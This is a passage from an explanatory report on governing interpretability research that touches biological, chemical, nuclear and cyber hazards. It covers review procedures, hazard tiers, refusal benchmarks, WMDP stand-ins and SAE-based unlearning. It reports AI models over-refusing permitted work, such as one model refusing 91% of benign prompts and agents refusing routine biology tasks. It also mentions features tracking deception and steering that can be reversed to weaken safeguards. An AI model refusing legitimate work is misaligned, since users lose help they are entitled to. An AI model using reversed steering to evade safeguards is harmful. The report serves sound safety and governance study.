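Researchers inside a large developer also work under its frontier safety framework, which sets out how the company will handle catastrophic risks. California's SB-53 requires large frontier developers to publish such frameworks and to cover their internal use of models in them. Each violation of a developer's own framework can cost it up to $1 million, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as one.

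Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Low scores are unsurprising because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their procedures. The scores also measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do, and some of the documents have changed since. For a researcher, it is more useful to know that seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit and that it was often unclear who could make or veto the final decision.

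Frontier frameworks mostly deal with what a model can do and which protections it needs as a result. An interpretability researcher could follow one and still not know whether to compile a list of alarming questions about disease, so a laboratory needs its own written rule for such decisions. The rule should name the concepts its researchers don't study, the person who can grant an exception, and the evidence that person needs.

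An attacker who read a precise list of forbidden concepts would learn what the experts fear most, which is the attention hazard that Bostrom describes. A laboratory can publish the categories and the procedure but keep the detailed list internal. Researchers elsewhere would then know that the rule exists and could copy its structure.

### Conference checklists and ethics statements

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors to complete a checklist with each paper. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models, image generators or scraped datasets. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and justify their answer. "Not applicable" means the paper poses no such risks. In its guidelines, NeurIPS suggests usage rules, restricted access or safety filters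 for risky releases. It accepts that many papers don't need safeguards, but asks authors to make a good-faith effort.

The question fits some of the disease team's outputs fairly well, although it wasn't designed for interpretability. If the team releases a probe, which is a small model, or a prompt file, which is a dataset, the question covers it, but not answers left in a log. Findings about what a monitor misses belong under a separate question on broader impacts. Under the guidelines for that question, authors should point out any direct path to a harmful application.

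Four interpretability papers from 2026 illustrate how differently researchers handle these matters, though they can't show how common each approach is.

Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, present a sparse autoencoder that can represent a concept with several directions instead of one. They test it on GPT-2 and Mistral-7B, with concepts such as the days of the week and the months. They answer "not applicable" to the safeguards question because their model is not at high risk of misuse, which is almost certainly right. They give the same answer to the question on broader impacts, saying the work has no broader societal impact. This is harder to accept, since their introduction presents this kind of research as important for making language models robust and aligned. A sentence or two on possible uses would have been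 a better answer.

*DUNE* acknowledges in its ethics statement that people could use its steering method to manipulate a model's outputs, and it relies on standard responsible-use practices. Those practices are surely enough for the paper's steering experiments, which removed objects, such as a cake, from the captions a model wrote for photographs. But the statement doesn't name the practices, so it offers little help to someone who wants to apply the method to a more dangerous concept.

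*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) is closer to the disease team's work. Morise collected harmful and harmless responses to harmful prompts, and used the difference between them to steer Llama 3.1 towards safer answers. In the ethics section, Morise explains that potentially harmful parts of any example are redacted because harmful content is not the paper's main objective. Morise also warns that steering is dual-use, since reversing the steering direction may make a model less safe.

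This is the most informative of the four, and readers lose almost nothing to the redaction because the argument doesn't depend on the redacted words. It has two gaps. Morise recommends safeguards that check a system's output, but someone running an open-weight model on their own machine can leave them out. The ethics section also doesn't discuss who can obtain the full set of harmful responses, which matters more than one printed example.

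Costa and Tolooshams (2026) include no ethics statement between the conclusion and references of *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. They study how SAE features overlap, mostly in a language model with 160 million parameters, and it is hard to think of a hazard they should have mentioned.

### Where reviews fail

A checklist that authors complete at submission comes too late to prevent some of the harm. By then the disease team already has its harmful prompts, and copies may exist on a computing cluster, in backups and on a co-author's laptop. A reviewer who objects to publication can't recall those copies. Pressure to approve is also greatest then, because the work is finished and a refusal would waste it.

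US biology policy sets better times for review, even though it doesn't prohibit this study. Researchers must assess a project before they apply for funds. If the work later appears to meet the definition of dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop at once and notify the funder within 24 hours. The disease team could likewise hold one review before anyone collects the prompts and another before release. It should also stop for another review if the experiment changes from saving activations to generating answers. That change may take only a few lines of code, so someone could easily make it without telling anyone.

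Reviewers also miss hazards they aren't trained to recognise. A machine-learning researcher may not be able to tell a dangerous question about a disease from a harmless one. The federal policy requires an institution's review body for potentially dangerous research to have at least five members with relevant life sciences expertise and no conflicts of interest. Five virologists would probably spot the dangerous question, but they might approve the release of the probe because they don't know that its weights can also be used to steer the model.

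The team needs both kinds of knowledge, but probably not a large committee. One biosecurity specialist and one interpretability researcher, neither on the project, would likely catch most errors of this sort. Specialists are much better placed to recognise a technical detail that shouldn't be in a prompt than to estimate the odds of an attack. Virologists' poor forecasts of the laboratory trial are a good reason not to trust such estimates. The specialist will have to see sensitive material, and the federal policy suggests non-disclosure agreements for such cases.

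The last common failure is approval without a record of the reasons. If the file contains only "not applicable", a later reader can't tell whether someone considered the risk or just wanted to finish the form. Stelling and colleagues found a similar problem with safety frameworks. Some companies had weakened their commitments, and without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders couldn't easily tell whether the changes were sensible.

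Records are particularly important when the answer is that a study is safe, because nobody is likely to look at it again. Under the US policy, the federal review body may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, meaning those in which a researcher declared that the definitions didn't apply. A team outside that system can still write its records as if someone will check them. For the disease team's study of the frontier model, one page would do:

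| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Stage | Before collecting any prompts |
| Rules | Purely computational, with no entity of concern; no technical specifics, so no export-controlled technology; written permission from the developer |
| Reviewers | One biosecurity specialist and one interpretability researcher, both outside the project |
| Approved | Saving activations for prompts that contain no technical details |
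| Not approved | Generating answers |
| Main reason | The probe needs only activations, so answers would add risk without helping to train it |
| Postponed | Whether to publish what the monitor misses |
| New review if | The team adds technical details, a foreign partner, another model or any laboratory work |

The record should describe the prompts by category and leave out their wording. Otherwise the team would create a second hazardous file, and administrators tend to keep review records for years.

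## Sorting concepts and prompts by hazard

According to its review record, the disease team may use prompts that contain no technical details, so somebody has to decide which prompts those are. The team needs hazard tiers clear enough that two people sorting the same prompt will usually agree. Many teams would start with a rule like "avoid CBRN and cyber", which, read literally, bans the sentence about a nursery that closed because of measles. Researchers would soon make exceptions, probably different ones, and after a few months nobody could say what the rule was.

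### Topic and specificity

The topic of a prompt is a poor guide to its hazard. A question about chemical weapons treaties shares a topic with a request for instructions to synthesise a nerve agent, but even a perfect answer to the question wouldn't help anyone make a weapon. The two prompts differ in specificity, which is how much usable detail a text contains or asks for.

The team should give each prompt a text tier, for what it already contains, and an answer tier, for what a full and correct answer would contain. A novice's one-line request for a recipe doesn't help an attacker, although the answer might. An expert's request for help with a failed experiment could itself contain a page of useful detail. If the team only saves activations, it should handle the file according to the text tier. Once the model generates answers, the higher of the two tiers applies.

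*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) contains 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group pose the same task and differ only in their level of biological risk. Applied Scientific's *RefusalBench* results page lists nine models that refused at least 95% of clearly dangerous prompts. Their refusal rates on benign prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6, whose refusals seem to depend mostly on the topic.

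A probe can make the same mistake. If the disease team's harmful prompts all mention pathogens and its ordinary ones don't, the probe may learn to detect pathogens rather than harm. Matched groups of prompts would make that less likely.

### BioTIER

The most detailed scheme for biology prompts comes from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, sort 542 prompts by who should get an answer:

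- Models should refuse 249 prompts to everyone, apart from specially vetted researchers who test whether safeguards work. These prompts cover subjects such as obtaining dangerous pathogens and getting round the screening of DNA orders.
- Models should answer 149 prompts only for verified researchers with institutional oversight. Many are about general methods that legitimate virologists use.
- Models should always answer the other 144. Sixty of these deliberately sit close to the boundary, for example by asking about virus structure or the principles of biosafety.

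Fifteen specialists with PhDs wrote the prompts, and each prompt needed consensus approval over three rounds of review. The history of biological weapons programmes appears in all three sets because the scheme treats a prompt's specificity separately from its topic. Models should discuss the diplomacy with anyone and historical release experiments only with verified researchers, but refuse to tell anyone how a programme overcame its technical problems.

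Marshall and colleagues tested 52 models between April and July 2026. Refusal rates on the 398 restricted prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also refused about 24% of the prompts it should have answered. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that these mistaken refusals mostly occur near the boundary of restricted content rather than on plainly harmless biology. Developers have also started to use the benchmark. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* gives Beam a score of 64.6% on the restricted prompts, the second highest of 13 models.

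These results are a reason not to sort prompts by whether a model refuses them. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 45.5% of the restricted prompts when the researchers first ran it and 73.5% in July, so the same prompt could have changed tier within weeks. Relying on the most cautious model's refusals would not solve the problem, because in one of the themes that models should refuse for every user, most models answered every prompt and even the strictest answered many. Marshall and colleagues withhold the theme's name, which is a sensible way to report a weakness without creating an attention hazard.

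BioTIER has limits as a model for the disease team's tiers. It sorts prompts by the answer they call for, so it supplies an answer tier but no text tier. It also records only whether a model answered, not whether the answer was correct or useful. Marshall and colleagues acknowledge that experts' judgements about thresholds are subjective, but they don't report how often the reviewers disagreed before reaching consensus. They also acknowledge that the middle set depends on checks that people could evade by sharing credentials, though this is less of a problem for a small research team that knows its own members.

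### Biosecurity Data Levels

A different scheme, proposed in *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026, in *Science*), attaches access rules to data. A companion paper by an overlapping group, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from the data in training.

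| Level | What a model could learn | Main access rule |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | No restriction |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with logs |
| BDL-2 | Properties such as host range, in virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity |
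| BDL-3 | Properties such as transmissibility, in virus families likely to infect people | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | What makes variants more dangerous than known natural strains, in families that could cause human pandemics | Screening of users in advance |

At the top two levels, researchers would bring their code to a secure computing environment, and only checked results could leave it. The rules would apply to newly created data, because nobody can withdraw data that is already public.

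There is some evidence that controlling data limits what models can do. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left certain viral data out of training, and the models did worse on tasks involving those viruses. When some of the companion paper's authors later trained Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, its predictions about such viruses improved. The finer distinctions between levels are less certain. The scheme assumes that measurements of what a virus does are especially valuable for training, but some models predict viral fitness from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues say that the levels would need revision if prediction from sequences alone works well in general.

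*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher who otherwise praises the proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues, asks how it would have worked early in that outbreak. The proposal would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That addresses most of the concern, but somebody still has to recognise the outbreak first, and delays do the most harm in the first few weeks.

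The levels apply fairly directly to training an SAE on a model of genomes or proteins. They don't work for the disease team's prompts, because a few hundred sentences would teach an AI model almost nothing in training but could still teach a person something. The procedure transfers better. Researchers would classify data before collecting it, get a decision by a guaranteed date and be able to appeal.

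Bloomfield and colleagues also want rules that leave little room for subjective judgement. They criticise older policies for relying on what is "reasonably anticipated", although their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 use the same phrase. They accept that a final version would have to specify virus families, types of data and quantities. The disease team's tiers also need to be more specific, since "no technical details" means little until the reviewers have agreed on examples.

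### BioRefusalAudit

*BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) is a sparse autoencoder (SAE) study that sorts its prompts into hazard tiers. It tests whether a model that refuses a hazardous question also shows signs of refusal internally, or whether features related to the hazard stay active. DeLeeuw, an independent researcher, built it in one weekend at a hackathon, largely on a consumer graphics card. Of the 75 prompts, 23 are benign, 30 are dual-use and 22 are hazard-adjacent. The benign and dual-use prompts are public, but anyone who wants the hazard-adjacent ones must sign an attestation.

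DeLeeuw ran the prompts through five small models and did the SAE analysis on two of them, Gemma 2 and Gemma 4. While the model wrote its answer, software recorded activations from a layer about halfway through and passed them to the SAE. DeLeeuw grouped selected features into five categories (biological content, hazard vocabulary, refusal, hedging and signs of deception) and averaged their activity over the answer. Automated judges separately labelled the answer as a refusal, a hedge, an ordinary reply and so on. The divergence score compares the two:

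D = 1 − cos(f, Tᵀs)

Here f is the list of five activity scores, s is the judges' label written as five weights, and the matrix T converts a label into the internal activity expected with it. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so D is 0 when the recorded activity matches the expected activity. In a toy example with two categories, a genuine refusal should give 0.9 for refusal and 0.1 for hazard vocabulary. If the recorded scores are 0.1 and 0.9 instead, the cosine is 0.18/0.82, or about 0.22, and D is 0.78.

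On Gemma 2, the average D was 0.47 for benign prompts and 0.67 for hazard-adjacent ones. However, DeLeeuw had fitted T on the same 75 prompts. With a T fitted on other prompts, the order of the tiers reversed, so this result is very weak evidence.

The separation was cleaner on Gemma 4, where D averaged 0.90 when the model answered and 0.25 when it refused, with no overlap. DeLeeuw treats this as the best sign that the score works, but it may only reflect the judges' label, which is one of the inputs to D. If f barely changed from prompt to prompt, D would take one value for answers and another for refusals regardless of what the model was doing internally. The small standard deviations within the two groups, 0.001 and 0.004, fit this explanation well.

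The small hazard set also caused a problem in training. No public SAE existed for Gemma 4, so DeLeeuw trained one, mostly on ordinary biology documents. Part of the training objective was meant to push benign and hazardous prompts apart, but it collapsed well before training ended. DeLeeuw concludes that 22 hazard prompts were too few. The resulting SAE reconstructs activations well, but nobody has shown that it detects hazard. An SAE for Gemma 2, trained with about 222 hazard-related documents from the public benchmark WMDP, kept some separation. If a team holds as little hazardous material as possible so that it is easy to protect, the set may be too small to train a useful detector.

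Sorting prompts into tiers can also lead researchers to misread what a feature represents. DeLeeuw chose features by how strongly they separated the high tier from the low one, but many of them tracked general technical and policy vocabulary. In a follow-up with 100 prompts per tier, the supposed refusal features were active on 82 of the benign prompts while the model was answering normally. DeLeeuw suspects that these features detect biology rather than refusal.

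Psilocybin is a hallucinogen with low toxicity, but US law places it in its most restricted category. In DeLeeuw's study, Gemma 2 refused between 25% and 50% of questions about growing it, but none of the hazard-adjacent biology questions. DeLeeuw suggests that refusal in some models depends more on legal status and cultural taboo than on danger.

The comparison is weaker than it looks. Gemma 2 hedged on all 22 hazard-adjacent prompts rather than answering them. Those prompts described a category of hazard, and when DeLeeuw used 100 prompts that were more explicit, the model refused 67. The other two models tested, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, refused hazardous biology more often than psilocybin. Each psilocybin figure also comes from only three or four prompts, although a follow-up with 27 prompts pointed the same way. Legal status can't fully explain the psilocybin refusals, since DeLeeuw found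 no refusals for growing cannabis, which is in the same legal category.

DeLeeuw's "hazard-adjacent" prompts are also much milder than those in BioTIER's top set. DeLeeuw wrote them to be suitable for a university biology lecture, and one published paraphrase is about public-health planning for airborne disease. BioTIER would probably class that as a prompt a model should answer. Teams should compare two schemes' definitions before comparing their results.

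### Dividing lines for each domain

The disease team can borrow three tiers from BioTIER and set handling rules for each, as with the data levels. Open material can go into any experiment and into the paper. Only named team members can use Restricted material, and a specialist approves each prompt. Nobody writes or collects Excluded material unless the reviewers grant an exception.

BioTIER covers only biology. SecureBio plans to extend it to chemical, radiological and nuclear material, but until then a team has to sort that material by hazard itself. A sensible starting point is whatever most limits an attacker in each domain.

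| Domain | Usually Open | Usually Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | How diseases spread and how vaccines work | Obtaining, enhancing or releasing a dangerous pathogen |
| Chemical | Treaties, industrial safety, treatment of poisoning | Making or delivering a weapon agent |
| Radiological | Radiation physics, medical uses, emergency response | Acquiring or dispersing a dangerous source |
| Nuclear | Reactor principles, deterrence, arms control | Weapon design |
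| Cyber | Defensive practice and basic concepts | Working attacks on systems that are still vulnerable |

The substance named in a chemistry prompt is weak evidence of hazard, because many toxic chemicals are widely used in legitimate industry. Classifying only synthesis questions as hazardous would also miss operational questions, where models helped with chemical plans in the trial by Gupta and colleagues.

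A radiological attacker who can get hold of an existing source doesn't have to manufacture anything, so questions about access and security matter more than questions about physics. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift in this area, which is a reason to put doubtful prompts in the higher tier.

Nuclear weapons are an exception because the law overrides the estimate of uplift. Weapon design stays Excluded even if a detail seems to add little risk, since it might still be Restricted Data.

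*Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 article by the AI security company Irregular, recommends judging cyber requests by how harmful they are, how much expertise they involve, who is asking and when. Irregular considers undergraduate-level material low risk because it is easy to find elsewhere, and suggests verifying users who want more advanced help. It also lists options between allowing a request and refusing it, such as allowing it but monitoring it.

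Timing matters far more in cyber than in biology. A method of exploiting a software flaw is most dangerous just after the flaw becomes public, and much less so once most systems have the fix. Cyber prompts therefore need a date for another review. The test of expertise has held up less well, because Irregular proposed it before models could break into whole simulated networks unaided. If a model can chain many basic steps into an attack, the difficulty of each step is a poor guide to the danger of the whole attack.

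### Twelve concepts and two reviewers

In this invented example, the disease team's two outside reviewers sort twelve concepts without consulting each other.

| Concept | Interpretability researcher | Biosecurity specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Contagious disease | Open | Open |
| Chemical weapons treaties | Open | Open |
| Treatment of radiation sickness | Open | Open |
| Nuclear deterrence | Open | Open |
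| Training staff to spot phishing | Open | Open |
| Illegal drugs of low toxicity | Restricted | Open |
| What makes a disease spread faster | Open | Restricted |
| Growing viruses in a laboratory | Restricted | Restricted |
| Exploiting software flaws fixed years ago | Restricted | Restricted |
| Exploiting newly disclosed software flaws | Restricted | Excluded |
| Production of chemical weapon agents | Excluded | Excluded |
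| Nuclear weapon design | Excluded | Excluded |

They agree on nine of the twelve, or 75%. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each reviewer assigned tiers at random but in the same proportions. The researcher used Open, Restricted and Excluded 6, 4 and 2 times, and the specialist used them 6, 3 and 3 times. So pₑ = (6×6 + 4×3 + 2×3)/144 = 0.375, and κ = (0.75 − 0.375)/(1 − 0.375) = 0.6.

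A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By common conventions 0.6 is moderate to good, but with only twelve concepts the approximate 95% interval runs from 0.21 to 0.99. Ordinary kappa also treats every disagreement as equally bad, though all three disagreements here are between neighbouring tiers. A weighted kappa that gives half credit for those is 0.7.

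Correcting for chance agreement matters most when nearly all items are harmless. Suppose two reviewers sort 100 prompts and each marks five as Restricted, with no overlap. They agree on 90% of the prompts, all of which neither reviewer restricted, but kappa is about −0.05.

The disagreements are more useful than the score. The researcher labeled the drugs Restricted because they are illegal, but they have no plausible role in a mass-casualty attack, so the concept becomes Open, though someone should still check the law. "What makes a disease spread faster" covers two concepts, and Restricted would be wrong for both. How epidemiologists measure spread is Open, while how to alter a pathogen so that it spreads faster is Excluded, which matches where BioTIER puts them.

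Neither reviewer is a cyber specialist, so they ask one about the newly disclosed flaws. The specialist recommends the Excluded category until most affected systems have the fix, with another review in six months. The team then adds the three decisions to its written rules and has the reviewers sort a new sample. The team should report the kappa from before the discussion, because agreement reached by talking doesn't show that the rules are clear.

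Each prompt gets its concept's tier by default. Someone still has to read every prompt, because a question filed under "contagious disease" can contain a detail that belongs in a higher tier.

### Common sorting errors

Keyword matching takes little effort but is unreliable. A search for "outbreak" will flag the nursery sentences and miss a dangerous request that names no disease. Marshall and colleagues varied the tone, length and directness of their prompts, and left the organism out of some, so that a model couldn't score well by spotting alarming words.

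Ordinary-looking work can also conceal hazards. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on biological research tasks, including 61 routine tasks and 46 fictional projects with a concealed hazard. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that refusal rates across 16 systems ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the concealed hazards. Many systems refused the routine tasks at least as often as the concealed hazards. A keyword search can first flag prompts for closer review, but a prompt shouldn't be considered safe just because the search didn't flag it.

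Confusing illegal with dangerous makes the psilocybin questions seem more hazardous than they are, and it can hide the hazard in a question about a legal laboratory method. The review record should list legal status under the rules that apply, separately from the tier.

The hardest error to catch is treating a set of items as safe because each is harmless alone, when together they are hazardous. Irregular gives the example of a port scanner, a tool that finds openings into a computer. Someone can get one by asking for a script that counts through a list and then for code that connects to a given port. For the disease team, this problem is more likely to arise in the prompt file. Any worried citizen might ask each question in it, but a few hundred such questions, ranked and annotated by specialists, are an attention hazard.

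The reviewers should therefore give the whole file a tier after sorting its contents, and that tier can be higher than the tier of any single prompt. SecureBio similarly requires an access request for all of BioTIER, including the harmless prompts, while DeLeeuw restricts access only to the top group. The disease team can reduce the problem by keeping the rankings and the reviewers' reasons in a separate file, because its probe needs only the prompts and labels showing which ones express harmful intent.

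## Replacing hazardous material with safer stand-ins

Once the disease team has sorted its prompts, it can often replace the worst of them with stand-ins, also called proxies. A stand-in is test material that resembles the hazardous material in the way that matters to the experiment but would do much less harm if it spread. How it must resemble the original depends on the research question. Sentences about bridges are enough to check that the team's code for training probes works, but not to test whether a model recognises someone planning an attack.

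| Stand-in | Example | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent knowledge | Published virology instead of weapon design | Testing whether a model has expert knowledge, or has lost it | The closer it comes to the hazard, the more hazardous it is |
| Harmless topic treated as forbidden | Stories about aliens | Developing a method and comparing it with others | Models have no reason to treat the topic as dangerous |
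| Synthetic prompts | Questions a model wrote, some with harmful intent | Training classifiers, which need many examples | The generator leaves patterns that a classifier can learn |
| Redacted text | A real prompt with its technical details blanked out | Studying tone or intent, and illustrating a paper | The blanks can give the answer away |

### Adjacent knowledge: the WMDP benchmark

The best-known stand-in for hazardous knowledge is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry that cost more than $200,000 to develop. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) divides knowledge into three bands. General science is worth keeping in a model, and instructions for weapons are too dangerous to publish even as test questions. The WMDP questions come from the middle band, which is knowledge that leads to those instructions,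 is closely related to them or forms one component of them. The researchers assume that a model without this middle band won't be much help with weapons instructions either.

Academics and technical consultants began with threat models, which are accounts of what an attacker would have to do. The biological model starts with choosing an agent, continues through repeated rounds of design, construction and testing, and ends with release. The cyber model has four stages, from gathering information about a target to keeping control of it after a break-in. The chemical model runs from obtaining materials to deployment. The experts then wrote questions that an attacker might face along the way. They deliberately covered some stages thinly, adding nothing, for example, on the release of potential pandemic agents beyond the historical material. They also favoured offensive over defensive knowledge,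 so that removing the tested knowledge from a model would harm defenders less.

At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality. The team immediately dropped any question that specialists flagged as sensitive. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more specialists examined every question in those subjects. Outside lawyers then checked whether the publication complied with US export controls.

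The benchmark has shrunk since its first release. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives the current counts for biology and cyber, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives the current count for chemistry.

| Subject | First release | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Cyber | 2,225 | 1,987 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 |

A multiple-choice question contains its own answer, so a team can't make it safer by stopping the model from replying. Some WMDP questions also concern subjects, such as getting around the screening of DNA orders, that BioTIER says models should refuse to discuss with ordinary users. The questions have been public for more than two years and probably add almost nothing to the risk. Even so, the disease team's specialist should read any questions the team plans to use before anyone copies them into a new file. Access to the 24,453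 papers behind the biology questions is more restricted, because researchers have to register before they can download the collection.

### What a WMDP score measures

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. That is slightly better than the 44% that Gemma 2B, a small model from Google, scored in a separate study. O'Brien and colleagues also showed three models the answers without the questions and dropped the 405 items that all three still got right, which left 868. They also made a second version with 1,076 items, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them.

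Dropping all 405 may be too strict. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in multiple-choice tests, notes that a model can sometimes infer the question from the answers, which takes some knowledge. Excluding such cases lowered the estimated share of items with shortcuts on one benchmark from 83% to 6%. This defence doesn't apply to the longest-answer rule.

Other critics object to what researchers conclude from the scores. Many researchers use WMDP to test unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model after training. *Position* (2024), a critique of unlearning benchmarks, found that 31% of that year's papers on unlearning in language models relied on WMDP or on TOFU, a benchmark built from invented authors. Li and colleagues had warned that testing on WMDP alone could create a false sense of safety, but most papers cite the benchmark without the warning. *K-Bench* (2026)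 adds that WMDP measures only the model's choice among four options. A model could choose wrongly and still reveal the fact when asked in another way.

WMDP is still a standard test. Inspect Evals, a UK government-backed collection of evaluations, lists it on its *WMDP* page. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) used it to compare unlearning methods on two old models, including the Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues used in 2024. Reusing the same test and model makes it easy to compare new methods with earlier ones. But WMDP is not a good test of whether a current frontier model is safe, because its questions measure factual recall, and the leading models can now plan laboratory work and operate equipment.

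WMDP is also a poor match for the disease team's main question, because it tests a model's knowledge and the team's probe is meant to detect a user's intent.

### Suppressing WMDP answers in Gemma 2 2B

WMDP fits better when the research is about knowledge. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried to suppress the biology in two small Gemma models, including Gemma 2 2B. They looked for SAE features that were often active on the WMDP biology papers and rarely active on Wikipedia text. Whenever one of these features became active, they replaced its value with a negative number:

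if zᵢ > 0, set zᵢ = −c

In a test on the older Gemma 2B, setting a feature to zero made no noticeable difference, so the value had to be negative.

Farrell and colleagues kept only the questions that a model got right in all 24 possible orders of the four answers, to avoid counting lucky guesses as knowledge. The older model had answered 560 questions correctly in the usual order, but only 172 of them in all 24. If those 172 are a fair measure of what it knew, it didn't know the answers to most of the questions it got right in the usual order.

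In Gemma 2 2B, changing 10 to 20 features suppressed a large share of the answers. This was about as many as RMU suppressed, a method that retrains a few layers so that hazardous text produces scrambled activations and ordinary text produces the usual ones. The SAE method did more damage than RMU to the model's performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions but less to its predictions of ordinary web text. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either SAEs or the ways of using them would have to improve a good deal before the approach could compete.

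Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, were more optimistic. They tested two variations of clamping on the base version of Gemma 2 2B. Clamp Prime intervenes only when a biology feature's activity passes a small threshold. Refusal Clamp also acts only when the biology features are active, but it changes a single feature that an automated labeller had associated with refusal.

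| Method | WMDP biology | Unrelated subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Khoriaty and colleagues combined the two columns into one score, which is higher when a model loses the biology knowledge and keeps everything else. Refusal Clamp scored 0.82, RMU 0.81 and Clamp Prime 0.80. These are the best results from a search over many settings, and the unrelated subjects contain only 725 questions, so the three methods are best treated as tied.

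It is also unclear why Refusal Clamp works. It sets the refusal feature to a large negative value, which one would expect to make refusals rarer. Accuracy probably falls because such a large change disrupts the model's processing. The modified model produced gibberish when Khoriaty and colleagues attacked it, which fits this explanation. Farrell and colleagues had tested for disruption directly by substituting random directions for the chosen ones. The random directions worked just as well in the older model but much less well in Gemma 2 2B, as one would expect if the chosen features matter.

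The choice of control questions is a more serious problem for both studies. These questions covered history, geography, human ageing and computer science, so a method that made Gemma worse at all biology, including the harmless kind, would look like a precise removal of dangerous knowledge. Farrell and colleagues describe one feature in the older model that responds to evolution, natural selection and adaptation, and that could suppress the answer to a WMDP question about antibiotic resistance in bats.

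Removing hazardous knowledge from a model can also remove harmless knowledge of related subjects. Li and colleagues used a forerunner of RMU to cut Zephyr-7B's score on WMDP's biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%. The model's average on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but its knowledge of introductory virology dropped sharply. Any team that uses WMDP should therefore include ordinary biology among its controls, as O'Brien and colleagues did.

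Neither SAE method removes anything from the model's weights. Someone who has the weights can switch the intervention off, so these methods could at most protect a model that its developer hosts.

### Harmless topics treated as forbidden

A team that is still developing a method may not need hazardous material. It can treat a harmless topic as if it were forbidden. The unlearning benchmark TOFU, for example, uses the life stories of 200 fictional authors. Because the facts are invented, researchers can compare a model that is supposed to have forgotten them with one that never learned them. MUSE, another unlearning benchmark, uses Harry Potter and BBC News.

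Work on a method called GRAM shows how far a team can get with safer stand-ins, and when it has to move on from them. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes this work, which the research company AE Studio did with Anthropic. The researchers wanted one model whose knowledge of a subject a developer could switch off. The usual alternative is data filtering, which leaves the subject out of the training text. Filtering works well, but every combination of permitted subjects needs its own training run.

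GRAM adds small modules to each layer of a transformer, one for each sensitive subject. The layer then computes

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + …

E₁ is the core, which is always on, so m₁ = 1. Each other E is a module, and its m is 1 when the module is on and 0 when it is off. When the model trains on virology, the core and the virology module both help predict the text. The virology module learns from every virology batch, while the shared parts of the model learn from only some of them, 30% in the tests on stories and 50% in the larger tests. Most of the virology knowledge therefore ends up in a module that the developer can delete.

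The researchers trained a model with 26 million parameters on 2 million synthetic children's stories covering 48 topics, and treated four topics, chosen alphabetically, as forbidden. They measured success with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.61 on a topic means that the model predicts stories on that topic as well as an ordinary model, trained on everything, did 61% of the way through its training. With only the module for alien encounters switched on, GRAM scored 0.99 on alien stories and 0.61 on stories about deadlines. Models trained on filtered data scored 0.99 and 0.65 on the same topics.

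This stage showed that the mechanism works and nearly matches filtering with about a fifth of the training compute. The runs were small enough for the researchers to repeat each one three times and try up to 20 forbidden topics, and they could fix mistakes without handling anything hazardous. The stage couldn't show how far a dangerous capability would fall. Even a model that had never seen a story about a deadline scored 0.65 on such stories, presumably because predicting a children's story mostly requires knowing ordinary English.

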